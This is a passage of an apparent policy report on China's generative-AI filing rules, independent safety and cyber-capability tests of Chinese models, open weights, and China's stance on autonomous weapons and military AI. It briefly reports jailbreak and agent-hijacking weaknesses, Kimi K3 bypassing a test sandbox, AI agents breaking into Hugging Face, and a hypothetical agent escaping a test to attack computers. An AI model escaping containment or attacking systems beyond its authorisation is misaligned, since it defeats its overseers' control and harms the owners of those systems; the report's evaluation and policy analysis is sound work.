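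The police also found many companies that had not registered their apps because the underlying model already had a filing. The bureau rejected this excuse and called filing an entry procedure rather than proof of safety. It concluded that most operators put their resources into making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over outputs and data.

The finding on training data raises doubts about the filing system, because a company must check the same matters before it files a model of its own. Some companies may have let their standards slip after approval, and others may have written generous self-assessments that officials accepted. The bureau did not say which was more common, how many companies it had inspected, how it had chosen them or how serious the faults were. It is also not neutral, since the police enforce the network protection scheme and benefit if companies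 take it more seriously. Even so, officials rarely publish such an unfavourable account of services that another Chinese regulator has allowed onto the market.

### Are filed models safer?

No published evaluation appears to compare filed models with similar unfiled ones. Such a study would be difficult because a Chinese chatbot that needs a filing cannot lawfully open to the public without one. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) notes that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot completed the process. Moonshot's Kimi is also in the registry.

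Independent tests can therefore show what weaknesses remain in models from companies that have been through filing, but not how much filing improved those models. Researchers may also test a newer version than the company filed, or test the model without the Chinese app's filters. Results differ a good deal across tests of political control, resistance to misuse, and dangerous capabilities.

**Political control.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many Communist Party talking points the answers agreed with. In Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26% of them, close to the result for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but they agreed with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

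CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement rather than refusal, so a chatbot that declined every political question might score low. Because Kimi K2 Thinking is available for download, the result suggests that developers have trained political answers into the model itself, at least in Chinese. The filing tests encourage such training.

**Resistance to misuse.** In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, and to jailbreaking, in which a user's prompt bypasses the safeguards. The DeepSeek models also repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as the American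 ones.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did no better on cyber misuse, the only kind of misuse for which CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or from carrying out simulated attacks. The assessment does not show that American safeguards would have worked better, because the testers had switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

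Chinese organisations also test models regularly. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These trends are for all the developers combined, so they can't show what Chinese rules achieved. Concordia AI also campaigns for more attention to such risks.

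The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes it as the most regularly updated of three Chinese evaluations the newsletter reviewed. The academy works through an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part. This gives it access that foreign testers lack, but it has to keep the companies' goodwill, and its parent ministry promotes the AI industry.

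Some AI companies outside China also have weak safety practices. DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did the American company xAI and France's Mistral. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies on areas such as governance and transparency as well as on how their models behave.

**Dangerous capabilities.** Safeguards matter more when a model can do serious harm. UK AISI and CAISI ran two hacking tests on Kimi K3. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In "The Last Ones", it must take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The comparison models were GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable downloadable model as of June 2026, and leading closed American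 models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 attempts | Not given | Up to 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the American leaders at writing exploits. The single takeover is harder to interpret, because with one success in ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone gives it access and directs it to attack. They also note that the simulated network had no active defenders, that the exercise did not penalise noisy behaviour, and that its designers had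 built in a route to the goal. They called their results preliminary and based K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

In August 2026 Kimi K3 also bypassed a sandbox at the British institute, Reuters reported.

American evaluators often measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should look instead at what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. This is the better approach for safety, because a capable model is just as dangerous to a poorly defended hospital whether or not a stronger American model exists.

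CAISI has an interest in the comparison, because the Commerce Department, to which it belongs, wants customers to choose American products. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But CAISI also publishes results less favourable to American models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's score of 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. It shared the work on Kimi K3 with a British institute, whose government is an American ally but has less commercial interest in the outcome.

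Together, the tests support the police bureau's criticism. Political training has a measurable effect in Chinese, but protection against cyber misuse was weak in the models the foreign institutes examined. The filing tests also largely prioritize political content over cyber misuse.

### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most of what people do with published weights.

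A criminal group in another country could download a Chinese model, retrain it until it no longer refuses to write malware, and run it on rented servers. The group would need no Chinese filing, the developer could not switch off the copy, and the filters in the developer's own app would not apply to it.

The filing tests still have some value for a downloaded model. Under the national standard, a model is tested without its outside filters, so the developer has to train some safety into the model itself. The downloaded model keeps that training if the developer publishes the version it tested. But a user can weaken the training, and the standard does not require the developer to measure how easily.

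Officials told a State Council press conference in July 2026 that downloads of Chinese open models had passed ten billion worldwide. One person or automated system can download the same model many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

Chinese regulators have begun to supervise parts of this activity at home. Between July and October 2026, companies filed ten services that run on phones. The CAC's campaign also removed nine open datasets. These measures cover products and websites within the CAC's reach but not copies abroad.

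Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy is dangerous too. Security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and use it for defence without the developer's permission. Reuters reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Chinese standards also envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models.

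This is a strong argument for outside access, particularly in a system that keeps its own test results private. Researchers can repeat a test on the same weights years later, whereas a company can change a closed service overnight. But the weights do not reveal what data the developer used or whether it had permission. And if an inspector finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies already in use. Inspection before release would keep much of the benefit and avoid the recall problem, but China's rules do not require it for a model that a developer only offers for download.

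### Standards and results that outsiders cannot see

Companies and researchers have sometimes had to wait months to read a standard after officials adopted it. According to CSET, the authorities finished the national standard for generative AI services in April 2025 and released it two months later. CSET's researchers had still not found the two companion standards on data eight months after officials adopted them.

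The drafts showed outsiders roughly what to expect, but the final text can differ in its details. The main standard, for example, dropped a draft clause on chip and software supply. Companies that helped write a standard know its contents early, while smaller competitors may have to prepare from an old version. Outside researchers cannot check a company's compliance with a standard they have not seen.

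More importantly, the CAC publishes neither assessment scores nor a summary of which tests companies most often fail. It has reasonable grounds for withholding some material. If it published its own trial questions, companies could train their models to pass them, and lists of blocked keywords would help people evade the filters. The keyword lists would also show exactly what the state wants to suppress, which is a less defensible reason to withhold them.

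Neither reason applies to totals. The CAC could publish the number of applications, refusals and repeat tests, and the range of scores for each group of risks, without revealing any test questions. The police bureau has already published one failure rate, for training data. If the bureau also published the number of companies it inspected and repeated the same checks each year, outsiders could begin to see whether compliance was improving.

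## 2023 to November 2026: human control of weapons in China's diplomacy

In 2022 China proposed to ban only autonomous weapons that have all five traits on its list. Since then, the main argument has been about when and where states should start negotiating a treaty. China says it supports a treaty, but it has abstained on at least three of the four UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In September 2026 it joined a consensus on what an agreement might contain. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave themselves two more years to write one, without deciding whether it will be binding.

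### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI, outside the UN. At the first, in The Hague that February, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a short, non-binding "call to action". China attended the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the final declaration.

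The choice of forum may be part of the reason. In its 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office rejected attempts to replace the UN as the place for arms control. But China had endorsed the text from The Hague, which also came from outside the UN, so it may have disliked something in the longer texts too.

### Four resolutions at the General Assembly

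The General Assembly cannot make binding rules on weapons, but its votes show where governments stand. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Vote | What the resolution asked for | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | A report on states' views | 164–5–8 | Abstained |
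| Full Assembly, December 2024 | A new UN forum to discuss the weapons | 166–3–15 | Not among those against |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | Completion of the CCW's work on the elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Negotiations in the CCW | 163–5–9 | Abstained |

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports the 2023 vote. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) describes the forum that the General Assembly created the following year. According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the forum. Another 15 countries abstained, but the UN summary does not name them.

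In December 2025 China abstained along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. By then the United States had joined the opponents. On 29 October 2026 China abstained again, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and about 92% of the countries that took part voted in favour.

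China calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for these weapons. That might explain an abstention on a resolution that encouraged talks elsewhere, but not China's vote in October 2026 on a resolution that asked the CCW itself to start negotiating. China's objection that year was probably to the timing or terms of the negotiation.

China seems more comfortable with UN talks on military AI in general. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but opposed this one as a step towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

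### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI. This was the first statement of its kind by the two countries' leaders. It was not a treaty, did not define human control, and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

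The wording covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information used to make it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision. Suppose software analyses radar and satellite data and reports incoming missiles, and a leader has a few minutes to respond and no independent way to check the report. If the leader orders a launch, the software has largely determined the decision even though a human made it.

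This matters especially for China because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If it chose to launch before incoming missiles landed, the warning system would be its only evidence that someone else had started a nuclear war. China wrote in the white paper that it was improving its strategic early warning, command and control, and capacity for rapid response. It did not say whether any of these use AI.

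The white paper describes China's nuclear command as "highly centralized". Units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, and China says its laws and technical safeguards prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. Centralised command makes it less likely that a junior officer or a local computer could fire a missile, but outsiders can learn little from this description about how far the people at the top rely on software. China also argued that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value at present, and that each state should decide for itself how open to be. This position leaves little room for inspections of nuclear command systems.

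In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a broader text. It demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI within it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. China did not, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* does not list it among the eight opponents at the committee stage either. But China may have abstained, so the vote does not show that it accepts the broader commitment.

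The American vote did not necessarily withdraw what Biden had agreed in Lima. A government can accept that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still object to UN demands about the systems that support that decision.

### "When the conditions are mature"

In October 2025, China told the First Committee that it supports negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations", which are provisional descriptions of the weapons under discussion, and on the scope of regulation. Scope presumably means which of those weapons the rules would cover and whether the rules would restrict development and sale as well as use.

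Since 2016, China has wanted a definition first. Governments normally settle definitions and scope during a negotiation, because a state will accept a broad definition more readily if the duties attached to it are light. If they must agree on both beforehand, they have to do much of the negotiating before talks begin. China also gave no date and no test for when conditions would be mature. Because the CCW works by consensus, China or any other member can prevent talks from starting by saying that conditions are not yet mature.

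One argument for waiting is that a treaty on autonomous weapons agreed quickly could leave out the countries most able to build them. Other countries quickly agreed the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines without China, Russia or the United States, and none of the three has joined it. South Korea's delegate made a related point in September 2026, saying that the work had to bring in all the major states.

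The argument against this is that the weapons may spread faster than states can agree on rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September 2026, Austria told the CCW's members that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues. States had already been discussing these weapons in the CCW for more than ten years.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French research institute, told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity, and she cited this phrase as an example. The phrase would suit a government that wants credit for supporting a treaty without having to negotiate one soon, but it would equally suit one that sincerely thought the talks premature. Other states accepted a characterisation eleven months later, and China's response to that would be a better indication of its intentions.

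### How China's wording changed in 2026

On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesperson, about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The journalist also mentioned the American military's extensive use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He objected to letting AI excessively influence decisions about war and to giving algorithms power over life and death.

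Ambassador Shen Jian spoke on 15 June at the UN exchanges that the Assembly had voted for in December. He called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said that weapons should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, addressed the First Committee on 8 October. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) lists his four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation.

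| Date | Source of the statement | Wording in English |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper | "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" |
| October 2025 | Delegation to the First Committee | Use of AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| March 2026 | Defence ministry | "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" |
| June 2026 | Disarmament ambassador | Relevant systems should remain under human control "at all times" |
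| October 2026 | Head of arms control | "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" |

The word "all" appeared in March and was gone by October, as was "at all times". These changes are weak evidence of a shift in China's position, because some of the versions are news reports or summaries in translation, and China had already written in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons must always remain under human control. No version explains which systems are "relevant". A government that counted only fully autonomous weapons as relevant could repeat any of these sentences while excluding many semi-autonomous ones.

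The March statement is more interesting because it came from the defence ministry, which used the same wording as the diplomats. However, Jiang was criticising another country's conduct, and he announced no rule for the People's Liberation Army.

Sun's principle of differentiated regulation probably refers to the risk tiers in China's 2021 paper and the two categories of weapon in its 2022 paper.

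### The text of 4 September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its task was to agree on "elements" of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it as governments commented. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The next day the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is the CCW's whole membership, but consensus means only that no member objected.

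In den Bosch described the text the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, which the treaty's members hold every five years or so. The account comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so its exact wording is unreliable. He listed these elements:

- a characterisation of LAWS, meant to remain useful as technology changes;
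- a statement that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human judgement and control to ensure that attacks comply with the law, with an explanation of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, so that people can understand how it will be used and what effects to expect;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

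The text has no legal force of its own. The group asked the Review Conference to endorse it "without prejudice" to later discussions, so a state that accepted a sentence in September can still oppose including it in a treaty.

**Human judgement and control.** Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Direct control could mean approving each strike. Indirect control could mean choosing the area, type of target and time limit, then launching the weapon and leaving it to find its own targets. Under China's 2022 paper, a swarm of drones that nobody can call back after launch would be unacceptable. The 2026 text might allow such a swarm if setting its limits in advance counts as indirect control, so China's published position may be stricter on this point than the text it joined.

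The final report was weaker than the draft that governments received in July. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes the July text in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Delegates' remarks at the preparatory meeting indicate what the final version left out.

| Subject | July draft | Adopted text, as delegates described it |
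|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | A requirement, with four specific measures for putting it into practice | Requirement and some measures kept; Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying them |
| Testing | Tests in realistic and variable conditions; reliable and predictable selection of targets | Measures against risk kept; France said technical details of testing were missing |
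| Changes to a weapon | Not described by the ICRC | France said two things were missing: legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission |
| Accountability | Not described by the ICRC | General measures included; France said their practical application was missing |

Drafts from 2025 contained another safeguard that was removed before July. It would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles, and the ICRC wanted it restored. A tank almost always remains a lawful target, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon that has already identified it as a military target might not detect the change. The July draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC wanted such a ban, arguing that a machine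 could not reliably recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering.

Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. In a Reuters report published on the final day of the talks and carried by Military Times, diplomats attributed late changes and deletions to the United States and Russia. The disputed passages included the section on human judgement and control. The diplomats said that Russia, India and Turkey were among the states that, like the United States, preferred guidelines to a treaty. The report did not mention China's position.

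At the preparatory meeting, China's delegate welcomed the report and praised the chair. He said that China supported the continued development of rules within the convention and hoped that the Review Conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, but China asked for neither.

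France said the report confirmed a double approach, under which states would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. China had suggested a similar division in 2022.

The characterisation, though, probably draws little from China's five traits. The chair's earlier drafts described a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention, and did not include China's conditions on termination, indiscriminate killing or evolution. Italy called the final characterisation broad, and the United States called it flexible, which suggests that those conditions are still absent. If so, China has accepted a wider description of the weapons under discussion than the one it proposed in 2018, but it can still argue that states should ban only the weapons that have all five traits.

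The missing limit on weapons that change their own mission is odd given China's position, since "evolution" is one of the five traits. No published account shows whether Chinese delegates tried to keep such a limit in the text.

The agreed characterisation met at least part of the condition China set in October 2025. Less than eight weeks after the group adopted it, China abstained on the resolution calling for negotiations. China may have considered the characterisation too provisional, or the question of scope still open. It may also have other, unstated conditions.

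### The AI dialogue with the United States

The United States and China had held one round of government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to resume after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The American announcement called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have published an account of one.

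An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and began to attack computers in the other. Officials in the first country could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and send technical details to help stop it. The channel would not restrict either country's weapons. Its value in a crisis would depend on whether officials answered promptly and whether the other side believed them, neither of which the announcement alone could guarantee.

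### The proposals before the Review Conference

Governments came to the Review Conference divided over what should happen next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The United States had suggested a five-year process that would end in a non-binding document, according to Excélsior.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, released a compromise on 23 October. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, contrasts this with the CCW's record of adopting no protocol since 2003. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new international law, and he sympathizes with the treaty's supporters.

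### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November and was due to end on the Friday. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Around the middle of the week, the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. Under consensus that was not enough, and the text became weaker in stages. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the sequence:

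1. Early in the week a clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". It would mainly set out existing law, and add rules "where appropriate".
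4. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
5. At about two on Saturday morning the draft said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

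Russia's delegation reportedly objected to both phrases dropped in the last step and said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The change of verb may matter less than the loss of the noun that specified the type of agreement. A mandate to "elaborate" can produce a treaty, as it did for the UN committee that wrote the recent convention against cybercrime. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's members have agreed only on "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a set of guidelines or a mixture.

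The GGE now has two years to develop that instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A single government can therefore object twice, first when the group agrees on its recommendation and again when the treaty's members decide whether to adopt it. A protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

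Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but the conference did not make a binding treaty the goal, although most participants wanted it to. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, explained that "diplomats are very slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

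### China's part in the outcome

The published accounts of the conference contain very little about China. Løvold, the Los Angeles Times and Africanews name Russia and the United States as the main obstacles, and Africanews adds Israel. None of the three reports a Chinese proposal, objection or concession. Much of the drafting took place behind closed doors. The campaigners' total of 98 governments does not by itself show whether China was among them.

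Any member could have blocked the final decision, and China did not. Three weeks earlier it had declined to support a call for negotiations but had not voted against it. In September it had asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The result suits that position well. The talks stay in the CCW, every step needs consensus, and states have put off the choice between a treaty and guidelines until they have discussed the content further. This does not show that Chinese delegates worked to remove "negotiate" or "protocol". Russia was already refusing "negotiate", and its objection was enough to decide the matter, so Chinese delegates could have stayed quiet whether they disliked the word or were prepared to accept it.

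## How Chinese military practice compares with the stated position

Chinese diplomats say that relevant weapons must stay under human control, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) decides how its own weapons work. Four kinds of evidence bear on what it does:

- Doctrine and military journals show what the armed forces let officers say in public, but not what orders a unit has.
- Procurement notices show what a unit wanted to buy and sometimes who won the contract. They don't show whether the product worked.
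- Weapons at parades and arms fairs show that a machine exists and what its maker claims for it. Spectators cannot see how much its software decides.
- Recorded use is the most direct evidence of what a weapon can do, although film of a strike rarely reveals whether a person approved it.

Even together, these sources leave large gaps. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI because they lack systematic and reliable access to information.

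### "Intelligentized" warfare and the commander

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes the three overlapping phases of military modernisation in Chinese doctrine. Mechanization brings modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through networks and data. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI, which the PLA hopes will let it decide faster and strike more precisely.

Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that Chinese military writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with software and officers sharing the work of command. But a commander saves time only by accepting the software's answers faster than his staff could check them. If software proposes a strike in ten seconds and the staff take twenty minutes to verify it, the enemy may move first, but if they skip the check, the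 commander's approval provides little human control over the strike.

The PLA says publicly that the commander decides. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (January 2025) reported a PLA warning that AI should guide human decisions and never replace them. A Chinese military article described by DT Next argues that AI cannot take responsibility for its decisions, and that human operators typically make the final decision even with advanced missile defences.

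Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the *PLA Daily* published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over AI, or final responsibility, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

That is a 3.4-fold increase, but articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems also rose 2.6-fold, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. The message became more common mainly because the paper wrote more about AI in command, not because its writers had become much more insistent. Lim classified the articles by keywords and nearby phrases, so his figures measure how often the paper used certain wording.

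The *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its articles show what the institution has authorised. Lim does not claim to know what individual officers believe. The finding is strong within that limit, because the newspaper held the same position for more than eight years while its coverage of AI became more enthusiastic.

The line still allows a good deal of autonomy. According to Lim, the paper allows commanders to delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as they keep the authority to intervene. This matches the supervised control that China's diplomats accept. A requirement of human responsibility is even looser, since an officer who launches a swarm without a radio link can still be answerable for what it does.

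Some outside analysts doubt that the technology is as advanced as PLA writing suggests. *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, argues that PLA writers expect more from AI than the PLA has demonstrated. It adds that these writers often treat AI as a shortcut to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

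*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the largest recent study of the PLA's AI procurement. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and many asked for small projects to be finished in three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

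Many of the requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and proposes what to do. Some units wanted tools to predict political unrest from news and social media. Others wanted software to find submarines by sonar, detect camouflaged objects or combine radar and video to follow a target on the ground. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, choose a weapon, attack and assess the damage. Most of the targeting requests dealt with the first three steps, and a few with the last.

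The requests therefore do not show that the PLA wants to remove people from the decision to attack. But someone who approves every strike can still depend on software for nearly everything they know about it. An officer who approved forty suggested targets an hour would have ninety seconds for each, and probably no second source to check the software against.

China's five-trait test for banned weapons does not cover this kind of software, which finds targets but does not itself kill. The gap also exists outside China. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that governments should treat software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, relaying a *Washington Post* report, says the UN talks of September 2026 dropped a clause requiring a person to verify AI-identified targets.

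Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because a supplier has agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading recipients. But an award does not prove that the work was delivered, and the many one-off contracts again look like experiments.

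The PLA also buys from companies known for civilian products. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA has requested DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and commercial language models. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen in one. The defence ministry and DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions about military use.

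A DeepSeek model may have passed the civilian regulator's tests for a public chatbot before the PLA adopts it. Those tests check for unlawful or harmful answers, not whether the model can distinguish a troop carrier from a school bus, so a civilian filing number is not useful evidence of the model's fitness for targeting.

The wish-list study's conclusions are limited because it covers no classified documents and does not count requests by type of technology or task. Its examples are also hard for other researchers to check, because Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online.

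### Swarms, uncrewed aircraft and homing weapons

**Drone swarms.** In one request, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres), according to Probasco and colleagues. The request is evidence of ambition, but it does not demonstrate autonomy.

A person could intervene in such a swarm by setting its area and permitted targets before launch, approving targets during the flight, or recalling it. If each of 80 drones reported one possible target every ten minutes, a single operator approving each attack would have 7.5 seconds per decision. Ten operators sharing the work evenly would each have 75 seconds per decision. The description does not include the number of operators, which heavily affects the pressure to let the software decide.

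Operators can recall a drone only while they have a radio link to it. At 320 kilometres, a low-flying drone is below the horizon for a ground antenna, so the signal has to pass through a relay or satellite, which an enemy will try to jam. The important design choice is what the drone does when it loses contact. People keep meaningful control if it flies home, but if it continues to attack, they lose control when the link fails, regardless of what the operator's screen was designed to allow.

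**Uncrewed combat aircraft.** The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China's military parade of September 2025 featured ground, underwater and aerial drones, including combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. A parade cannot establish whether the aircraft on display were real or models, or how they would behave in combat.

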